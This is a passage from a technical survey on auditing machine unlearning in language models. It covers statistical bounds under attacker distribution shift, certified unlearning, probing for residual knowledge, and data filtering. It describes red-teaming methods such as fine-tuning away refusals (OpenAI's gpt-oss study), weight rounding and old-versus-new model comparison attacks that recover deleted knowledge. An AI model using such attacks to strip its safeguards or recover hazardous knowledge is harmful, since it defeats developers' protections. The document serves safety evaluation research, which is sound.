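An auditor can also limit the average difference between Q and D instead of the largest ratio. The chi-square divergence is

χ² = sum over a of D(a) · (Q(a)/D(a) − 1)²

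The difference p_Q − p_D equals the covariance, under D, between the ratio Q(a)/D(a) and the success rate s(a). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of the ratio is χ², and the variance of s(a) is at most p_D(1 − p_D), so

p_Q ≤ p_D + √(χ² · p_D(1 − p_D))

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists an equivalent inequality among several of this kind. With a p_D of 1% and a χ² of 1, the limit is about 11%. The paper also gives a simpler bound, p_D + TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and D assign to any one set of attacks.

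Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let b be 1 minus its square, which is the sum over a of √(D(a) · Q(a)). As long as b is at least √p_D, their bound on an error rate becomes

p_Q ≤ p_D + 2b · √((1 − b²) · p_D(1 − p_D)) + (1 − b²)(1 − 2p_D)

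The table applies all four bounds to a p_D of 1%.

| Attacker | Ratio M | Chi-square | Total variation | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws only from a particular half of D | 2% | 11% | 51% | 60% |
| Draws only from a particular tenth of D | 10% | 31% | 91% | 95% |
| Draws from D 90% of the time, otherwise uses one attack with a weight of 0.1% in D | None | 32% | 11% | 15% |
| Draws from D 90% of the time, otherwise uses an attack outside D | None | None | 11% | 17% |
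| Always uses one attack with a weight of 1% in D | None | None | None | None |
| Always uses an attack outside D | None | None | None | None |

The ratio bound is the best one for an attacker who uses only part of D, but a single heavily weighted attack makes it useless. The bounds in the last two columns remain useful for an attacker who mostly follows D but occasionally uses attacks outside it, even though those attacks make both M and χ² infinite.

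All four assumptions fail for an attacker who always uses one rare attack, because a p_D of 1% does not limit the success rate of an attack with a weight of 1% or less.

### Where the limit on the shift comes from

The auditor has to supply M or one of the distances. Weber and colleagues could calculate theirs in an experiment with coloured digits because they had created the shift. In their training data, low digits were green and high digits were red, so the classifier learned to sort digits by colour. They mixed in digits with the colours swapped, in known proportions, and their certificate followed the rising error rate quite closely. In principle, an analyst could estimate the distance from samples of the new distribution, but Weber and colleagues describe this as largely an open problem, and an auditor who tests a model before release has no sample of its future attackers.

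*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much certification depends on this information. It studies a question-answering system that must answer a minimum share of new traffic and keep its errors below a limit, and it assumes a known cap on the ratio between new and old traffic. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method given the exact ratios certified the system in 583, while one that had to estimate the ratios certified it in 8. Neither method certified the system in a setting where it failed either requirement. A baseline that guarded against the worst shift in a permitted set certified it in none.

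That baseline comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a method for finding decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a set. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann describe sets that contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the historical data. If the data comes from the distribution they care about, analysts can shrink that distance as data accumulates. An auditor cannot shrink the distance this way, because running more attacks does not bring D closer to Q.

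An auditor can still report how large a shift the result would survive. *The s-value* (2021) proposes such a measure for statistical estimates, limited to shifts within the original support. If a leak rate of 5% is acceptable, the result holds up to an M of 5 after 300 failed attacks with no successes, and up to an M of 50 after 3,000. Readers can then judge whether real attackers are likely to exceed that limit.

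*The s-value* also considers shifts in only some variables, with everything else distributed as before. In an audit, the attacker might use the attack families in different proportions but sample within each family as the auditor did. Suppose 30 independent attacks from each of ten families all fail. Dividing the 5% error rate among the families gives an upper bound of 16% on the success rate of each family, and therefore of any mixture of them. The bound holds for any M, even if the attacker uses only the best family, but not if the attacker also picks the best prompt within that family.

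### Models that respond similarly to similar attacks

An assumption about the model can cover an attacker who picks a single attack. Let d(a, b) be some measure of the distance between two attacks, and suppose that

|s(a) − s(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b)

so that L limits how quickly the success rate can change. If every attack in a set lies within distance r of one that the auditor tested, then no attack in the set has a success rate more than L · r above the highest rate among the tested ones. This is a worst-case claim about the whole set, so D no longer matters.

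Testing a grid of values may be practical for a single setting, such as the learning rate of a fine-tuning attack. If the setting is scaled to run from 0 to 1, an auditor can test ten levels, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every value is then within 0.05 of a tested one. If the Lipschitz constant L is 1, the success rate at an untested value is at most 5 percentage points above the highest tested rate.

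Testing ten settings at ten levels each requires 10^10 combinations. At one GPU-hour per run, a single GPU would need more than a million years. The guarantee would also be weak, because an untested attack could differ by 0.05 in all ten settings at once. If each setting has an L of 1, the gap grows to 50 points, and reducing it to 5 would take 100 levels per setting, or 10^20 combinations. The auditor would also have to repeat each run many times to estimate a success rate, because a single run shows only whether the attack succeeded that time.

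Measured results often change too abruptly for a coarse grid. For example, rounding the weights of the unlearned Harry Potter model to 8 bits made little difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reversed most of the unlearning. Che and colleagues found that only one of nine short fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy on hazardous biology questions by more than 10 percentage points. Some of that unevenness may be due to random seeds, since Qi and colleagues showed that seeds matter a great deal for TAR. The success rate s(a) averages over seeds, so it could change more gradually than single-run results.

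Even choosing a distance between prompts is difficult. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* counts how many tokens differ and notes that a few meaningful edits can turn a safe prompt into an unsafe one. Its certificates therefore cover only a narrow neighbourhood around each prompt. The judge models that score the attacks can also be sensitive. According to *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, small edits to a judge model's instructions can change its decisions.

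Calculating L from the weights is impractical for a large model. Weber and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard for a common type of neural network, and that the available estimates become too loose to be useful as networks grow. An auditor can estimate L from the steepest change between two tested attacks, but that gives only a lower bound, because a narrow peak between the tested points would not show up in the data.

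For some attack settings, the auditor might instead assume that the success rate never falls as the setting increases. If longer fine-tuning always recovers at least as much, one test at the longest duration covers all the shorter ones. This assumption can also fail, because the unstable early steps of the attacks on TAR showed that a more aggressive setting is not always more effective.

### Testing with a stronger attacker

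Che and colleagues argue for testing language models by tampering with their weights, even when real attackers will only be able to send prompts. They cite the engineering practice of designing buildings to withstand several times the expected load.

Part of the argument is a matter of logic. Someone who holds the weights can run every prompt that a user of the hosted model can, and can also change the model. The best attack available to that person is therefore at least as successful as the best prompt. But an auditor knows only the best tampering attack that the auditor found, and has to assume that

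success of the best tampering attack found ≥ success of the best prompt that real attackers will find

Che and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning and prompts may exploit different weaknesses. A model that withstands fine-tuning could therefore still be vulnerable to prompts.

In their experiments, fine-tuning matched or beat the input attacks on nearly all of the unlearned models, which makes the assumption plausible for similar models. But an auditor applying this pattern to a new unlearning method has evidence from at most eight methods. Even if the pattern had held every time for all eight, the 95% upper bound on the share of methods for which it fails would be 31%.

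The pattern is least reliable for a defence built to resist the stronger attack, because it may protect only against that attack. TAR's developers trained it to resist fine-tuning, but changing the question format exposed much of the knowledge in its first published version.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

In 2025, before publishing the weights of its language model gpt-oss, OpenAI used its own training system to simulate a strong attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

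They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. Training improved its hacking scores only slightly, within the margin of error, and the other techniques the researchers tried added at most four percentage points. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

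The evidence is strong for attackers with less skill, data and money than the researchers, and weaker for others. The researchers admit that they may not have reached the model's full potential. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Published weights also remain available as training methods improve, so an attack stronger than any likely attacker could mount in 2025 may be feasible for one a few years later.

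The study's confidence intervals come from resampling test results. They show how precisely the researchers measured the models they had trained, but do not cover how well another training run might have worked.

The approach is appropriate for measuring what an attacker could achieve in total. An unlearning auditor could copy it, but to measure what unlearning left behind, they would also have to run the same attack on a retrained model and compare the two scores. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which depends on knowledge that someone tried to delete. The training data also included questions from WMDP, the benchmark that many unlearning studies use as their test.

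### Looking for knowledge inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's weights can also look for retained information without finding an attack that extracts it. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do this with linear probes, which here use a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict whether an input belongs to the forget set.

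They train one probe on the final hidden layer of the original model and another on the same layer of the unlearned model, and push the two probes to agree. The part of the information that both models share is the "residual knowledge":

residual knowledge = H(Y) − average prediction loss of the two probes

Here Y is the label (forget set or not), and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the activations. If the two labels are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. A score of 0 then means the probes do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they are always right.

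On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. Across three model families, the score's correlation with the success of two attacks that reverse unlearning ranged from 0.45 to 0.71. A membership inference test did worse in every comparison, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51.

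But a linear probe is also a restricted attacker. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, and they match for inputs in the forget set and differ for all others. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation alone is related to the label, and a linear probe scores 0 bits. A small neural network that compared the two activations would score 1 bit. The probes also read only the final hidden layer, while a fine-tuning attack can use information in earlier layers that never reaches the final one.

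The score is therefore a lower bound on the information in the activations. Goel and colleagues see this as a strength, which it is for showing that a model has failed to unlearn, because a high score is good evidence that some information remains. They also suggest that a score near zero could certify unlearning, but they later state that they cannot provide certified guarantees.

An upper bound on the information would be much more useful for deciding that a model passes the audit. If the activations contained only 0.002 bits about a binary label with even odds, then by the binary form of Fano's inequality, no classifier could predict the label correctly more than about 53% of the time. A linear probe that extracts 0.002 bits does not establish such an upper bound, because another classifier might extract more.

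The results for RMU suggest that the difference matters. RMU had the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods in the study, so an auditor who had seen only the probe scores would have expected it to leak less than NPO. But it leaked more than NPO under the English TOFU prompts that Gupta and colleagues used. They used a smaller Llama model, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable.

The probes also predict a label rather than the forgotten answers. A model might still recognise a fictitious author's name after losing every fact about her, and the audit would count this as residual knowledge. The retrained model's low score makes it unlikely that the probes were detecting only differences in the questions' wording. But recognition and recall are different risks, and an auditor concerned with recall would need probes that predict the answers.

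### Which assumptions an auditor can check

Audit data can show that one of these assumptions is false, but it can confirm none of them for attacks that nobody has tried.

| Assumption | What the auditor can check | What the auditor has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stay within M times the weights in D | The largest M for which the bound is still acceptable | That real attackers stay below it |
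| Attackers change only the mix of families | The success rate in each family | That they choose at random within a family |
| Success changes slowly between similar attacks | Whether it jumps between tested attacks | That there is no narrow peak between them |
| The test attack is stronger than real ones | Whether it beats known weaker attacks | That it also beats unknown ones |
| A low probe score means little knowledge remains | Whether other probes or attacks find more | That no other method could |

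Attackers' choices are easiest to study when a company hosts the model, because its logs contain real attacks. Suppose an auditor picks 200 logged attacks at random and finds that all belong to the ten families in D. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of similar attacks fall outside those families. Adding this to the 16% bound for any mixture of the ten gives a bound of about 18%. The confidence falls to 90% because either bound could be wrong.

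That figure would describe attackers who resemble those in the logs and who choose at random within each family. It would leave out any attack the company failed to recognise, and successful attacks may be the hardest to recognise. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can attack the model on their own computers, and the auditor has no logs to sample.

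## Guarantees that hold for every attacker

Certified unlearning needs no assumption about which attacks people will choose, because its proof concerns the procedure that produced the model.

### The definition

Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure releases, and V a model from a reference procedure that uses only the retained data. Both are random, because training and unlearning use random numbers. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every measurable set S of possible models,

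Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V in S] + δ

and the same holds with U and V exchanged. The word "measurable" excludes only sets too irregular to have a probability. ε limits how much more likely any kind of model can be after unlearning than under the reference procedure, and δ allows a small extra probability on top. If both are zero, U and V have the same distribution.

The reference procedure can differ from ordinary retraining. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that it only has to exist in theory, so nobody needs to run it. Their reference is mostly the unlearning procedure itself, applied to a model trained without the forget set.

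### Why the guarantee covers adaptive search

An attacker who has the released model might send it thousands of prompts and rewrite the ones that fail, or might fine-tune or round its weights. The inequality covers any such search, and the argument for this has four steps.

1. Everything the attacker does depends on the released model and on random numbers r that are unrelated to how the developer made it. These include the random numbers used to sample the model's answers.
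2. For a fixed r, the whole search succeeds on some models and fails on others. Let S_r be the set of models on which it succeeds.
3. The inequality holds for every set of models, so it holds for S_r.
4. Averaging over r gives

Pr[search succeeds on U] ≤ e^ε · Pr[search succeeds on V] + δ

This property, called post-processing, means that no calculation on a certified model can weaken its guarantee. The inequality contains neither the attack distribution D nor a limit on the attacker's attempts or computing power. It also rules out the rare secret trigger that random sampling would miss, because a prompt that worked much more often on U than on V would make the inequality false.

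Suppose a search succeeds 2% of the time on the reference model. With an ε of 0.5 and a negligible δ, it succeeds on the unlearned model at most 1.65 × 2%, or 3.3%, of the time. With an ε of 5, the multiplier is 148 and the product is above 100%. Swapping the two models in the inequality and applying it to the search's failures gives a slightly better limit. The failure rate on the unlearned model must be at least 98% divided by 148, or 0.7%, so the success rate is at most 99.3%.

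| ε | Limit if the search succeeds on 2% of reference models | Limit if it succeeds on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Each limit is relative to the success rate of the same search on the reference model. More attempts can raise the success rate on both the unlearned model and the reference model, and an attacker who fine-tunes either one on the forgotten facts will succeed.

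The probabilities in a certificate also include the randomness of training and unlearning, so the certificate describes the procedure that made a model, while a sampled bound describes one fixed model. A 3.3% limit is consistent with a procedure that produces a completely vulnerable model 3.3% of the time and a safe one otherwise, so a developer could still release a vulnerable model.

### The price of a proof

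Most certified methods add random noise to hide whatever the forget set left in the weights. The simplest one shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that the whole list of weights has length at most C, and then adds Gaussian noise to each weight. Koloskova and colleagues give the required variance as

8C² · ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 19 times C, which would leave little of the original model intact.

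Methods that need less noise usually rely on assumptions about the loss, the error that training minimises. Many require it to be convex, which holds for simple models such as logistic regression but not for neural networks. According to Koloskova and colleagues, earlier proofs for non-convex losses still required smoothness, and some required a unique best model. Their method needs none of these assumptions. It fine-tunes the model on the retained data, limits the size of each update or of the weights, and adds noise at every step. No step uses the forget set, so the noise gradually hides that set's influence, while the training repairs some of the damage the noise does to the model.

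In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) measured how much such a guarantee affects accuracy on a convex problem, recognising handwritten digits with logistic regression. They deleted 100 writers' data, one writer after another, with an ε of 0.5 for each. Accuracy was 88.4% before any deletion. It averaged 81.0% with five training steps per deletion and 87.4% with 51, about a quarter of the steps needed for full retraining. Another approach adds the noise during the original training, so that later deletions need no work. Its accuracy was 76.6% from the start, or 79.6% when they limited how much data each writer contributed.

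The survey *SoK* (2026) still lists certification for non-convex models as a barrier to using certified unlearning on large models. Without a proof, results can depend on the model's earlier training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning a harmful reply from Llama-3.2-3B after six different training sequences. A differently worded harmful reply also became less likely after two of the sequences, but only the targeted wording did after the other four.

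### Knowledge that the retained data supplies

Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that the model is close to one trained without the forget set. A model can sometimes infer a forgotten fact from the data it kept. For example, if it retains the facts that Ana's mother is Marta and that Marta's husband is Luis, it may still infer that Luis is Ana's father. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes a stricter goal, "deep unlearning", which requires that nobody can deduce the removed fact from the facts that remain.

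The problem also arises without an explicit chain of facts. Retrained models often answer TOFU questions correctly, including some whose answers look hard to guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) suggests that the models infer some of these answers from similar examples in the retained data.

The forget set may also be incomplete. If 50 documents mention a dangerous technique and the developer lists 40 of them, the reference model has still been trained on the other ten. Koloskova and colleagues say their method removes the influence of particular training examples, which is different from removing a topic. A certificate therefore suits a person who wants their own records deleted better than a developer who wants to remove all knowledge of a subject from a model.

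### Attackers who kept the old model

The post-processing argument assumes that the attacker's other information is unrelated to how the developer trained the model. A copy of the model from before unlearning breaks this assumption, and comparing the two versions can reveal what changed. If a company publishes the exact total of its employees' salaries before and after Alice deletes hers, anyone can subtract to find her salary, even though both totals match what recalculating from scratch would give.

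Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used this idea to attack language models retrained without the forget set. Their attacker has both versions and knows the first half of each deleted passage. To choose the next token, the attacker scores each candidate by

log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are its probabilities under the two models and w sets how strongly the difference counts. Suppose w is 2. A token whose probability fell from 0.3 to 0.1 then beats one that stayed at 0.4, although the old model preferred the second. The attacker considers only tokens that the old model found reasonably likely, which keeps the text coherent.

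On the benchmark MUSE, with the small model Phi-1.5, the retrained model alone completed 0.4% of the deleted passages exactly, the old model alone completed 10.1%, and the two together completed 22.4%. With the larger Llama 2 (7B), the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%, so most of the leakage there came from the old model, which unlearning cannot take back.

Benarroch and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that the developer withdraws the old model when releasing the new one. A company that hosts its model can do this, although users may have saved earlier outputs, but a developer who has published the weights cannot.

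Deletion can also expose people who did not ask to be deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, the median is 40. When the person who earns 60 leaves, the median (taken as the lower of the two middle values) becomes 30, which is someone else's salary.

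Cohen and colleagues prove that, for one task, an algorithm can protect everyone's privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. But if the system must behave as if retrained after each deletion, an attacker who controls a tiny share of the records can reconstruct almost all the others by deleting the controlled records one by one. Cohen and colleagues propose a separate definition to protect the people who remain, which requires that someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions learn no more about the remaining data than the first model and the deleted records already reveal. Publishing exact salary totals meets this definition, even though it exposes the salary of the person who leaves.

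### Deletion requests chosen after seeing the model

A certificate covers attackers who adapt their attacks to the released model, but it may not cover deletion requests that depend on that model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an innocent case, in which someone tries the released model before deciding whether to ask for deletion.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that deletion requests chosen after seeing the models can defeat SISA, an unlearning method that otherwise has a perfect guarantee. SISA randomly divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. When someone asks to delete a record, the developer retrains only the models that used it. If people choose their requests without seeing the models, the result has exactly the same distribution as full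 retraining.

In their counterexample, every training example appears twice, and SISA divides the data among three models that memorise it. The vote is right when the two copies went to different models, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If an adversary then deletes every example that the vote gets right, both copies of each remaining example went to the same model, so the vote is wrong on all of them. Full retraining would divide the data afresh and again get about two-thirds right. Anyone could tell the unlearned models from retrained ones, because the pattern of deletions still reflects the original random division.

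Gupta, Jung and colleagues therefore wrote a definition that conditions on the requests. With probability at least 1 − γ over the sequence of requests, every set E of models must satisfy

Pr[unlearned model in E, given the requests] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained model in E] + β

They prove that a method with a guarantee for requests fixed in advance also meets this definition, with weaker parameters, if its published outputs reveal little about the random numbers used in training. They admit that the resulting parameters are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, though, modest noise stopped their attack on SISA.

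Even this definition does not rule out every leak, because deletion requests can carry information. If Bob asks for deletion only when Alice's record mentions him, his absence reveals something about her record even after it has been deleted. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) constructs an algorithm that satisfies a stricter version of the definition and still exposes deleted records.

A guarantee can also fail when deletion requests are related. Benarroch and colleagues certify each deletion separately, on the assumption that requests are independent. They tested this assumption with an artificial user whose data consisted of 16 copies of one mislabelled image. When they deleted the user in a single request, they measured a leakage of 0.15 with an attack, within the certified limit of 0.30. When they split the same data into eight requests and certified each one, the leakage rose to 0.91, about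 three times the limit. For an ordinary user, the leakage never exceeded 0.14.

### Audits that can refute a certificate

An audit can serve a proof by testing whether a claimed ε is too small. If a search succeeds with probability p on the unlearned model and p_0 on the reference model, rearranging the inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((p − δ)/p_0)

If the rates were 60% and 2% and δ were negligible, ε would have to be at least 3.4, which would refute a claim that ε is 0.5. Because these probabilities describe the procedure, the auditor has to repeat the training and unlearning many times to estimate them.

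Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, developed a more efficient test. In one version, they divided 4,500 small colour images from the CIFAR-100 dataset into six batches. In each run, they trained a small network on the retained images plus three randomly chosen batches, then unlearned those three. The auditor examined the unlearned model and guessed which batches it had been trained on.

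There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six. With an ε of 0.5 and a δ of zero, each choice produces a distribution of models within a factor of e^0.5 of the reference, so any two choices are within a factor of e of each other. The auditor can name the right three batches at most e/(e + 19), or 12.5%, of the time, compared with 5% by random guessing. A significantly better record would refute the claim. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also gave credit for partly correct guesses and converted the average score into a 95% lower bound on ε.

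The lower bound was about zero at every setting for the certified method from Koloskova's group. For methods without a valid certificate, it often exceeded 50 or 60 on CIFAR-100 but was much lower on text from Shakespeare's plays. The figures below are for forget sets chosen at random from CIFAR-100 and by role from the Shakespeare text.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare |
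|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Training in reverse on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| One large correction plus noise (Hessian-based) | 142.5 | 4.2 |

The Hessian-based method's proof holds only for convex losses. Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the method to a neural network and got the highest bound in the study. A developer who relied on that proof without checking its assumptions would have claimed a guarantee that the model did not have.

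The low bounds are much less informative. Training in reverse has no certificate, yet its bound on Shakespeare was 0.17. The certified method's bound also stayed near zero when its target ε was 100,000, a value that guarantees nothing. With only six batches and 100 runs, an auditor who guessed perfectly could not have shown an ε above about 3.2. The tests of uncertified methods on CIFAR-100 treated all 4,500 images separately, so they could produce far higher bounds. The researchers used larger batches for certified methods because single images gave the auditor too little to detect.

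A failed attack in such an audit therefore neither refutes a certificate nor provides one. The certified method's guarantee comes from its proof, and the audit is useful mainly for catching mistakes in the assumptions or the code. This audit also tests only claims with a δ of zero, while most methods based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. On simple convex problems, its bounds came closer to the certified values.

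### A score defined over all adversaries

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, define the quality of unlearning through a game. A challenger randomly splits the data into a retained set, a forget set and an equally large test set, trains a model on the first two, and unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and examples drawn either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "test set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible splits. The score is

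quality = 1 − the supremum of the advantage over all efficient adversaries

where the supremum is the smallest number that no adversary's advantage exceeds. Retraining scores exactly 1, because over all the splits, each example is equally likely to be in the forget set and the test set. A certificate guarantees a score of at least

4(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1

which is 0.51 for an ε of 0.5 and a negligible δ. For an ε above about 1.1, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

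This definition is a worst-case claim about all efficient adversaries, but Tu and colleagues say nobody can calculate the supremum exactly. They instead ran a few standard membership inference attacks that judge one example at a time, and used the most successful one. A stronger attack could only lower the score, so the reported number is an upper estimate of the true quality.

Their results suggest the gap can be large. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method 0.888, while a model with no unlearning scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute the 0.587 score partly to the weakness of existing attacks. The scores can still help rank methods, since the ranking stayed consistent across their experiments, but a score of 0.888 does not mean every adversary's advantage is below 0.112.

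### Models that never saw the data

A developer can avoid unlearning by removing unwanted documents before training. For those documents, the model is its own reference, so ε and δ are both zero. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms from papers on hazardous biology, and the stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The removal caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

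They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than unfiltered models with safeguards added afterwards. Earlier studies had typically broken such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous biology. This supports the view that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because an attacker could not restore it without supplying relevant text.

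O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when each question came with a paper's abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

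The experiments covered one model size, and none of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which models can answer correctly by guessing. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The effect of scale needs more testing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. It also measures, by its account for the first time, how much compute an attacker needs to restore lost abilities in biological models of different sizes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training in reverse on the unwanted subject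 during pretraining. With 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model then took an attacker over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Auditors also need to know what the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. Here a sampled bound applies to a real population, because auditors can draw documents at random from the filtered training data. If experts checked 3,000 documents and found nothing hazardous, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% are hazardous. In a collection of 100 million, that still allows up to 100,000 hazardous documents, and the sample would not show how much a model could learn from them.
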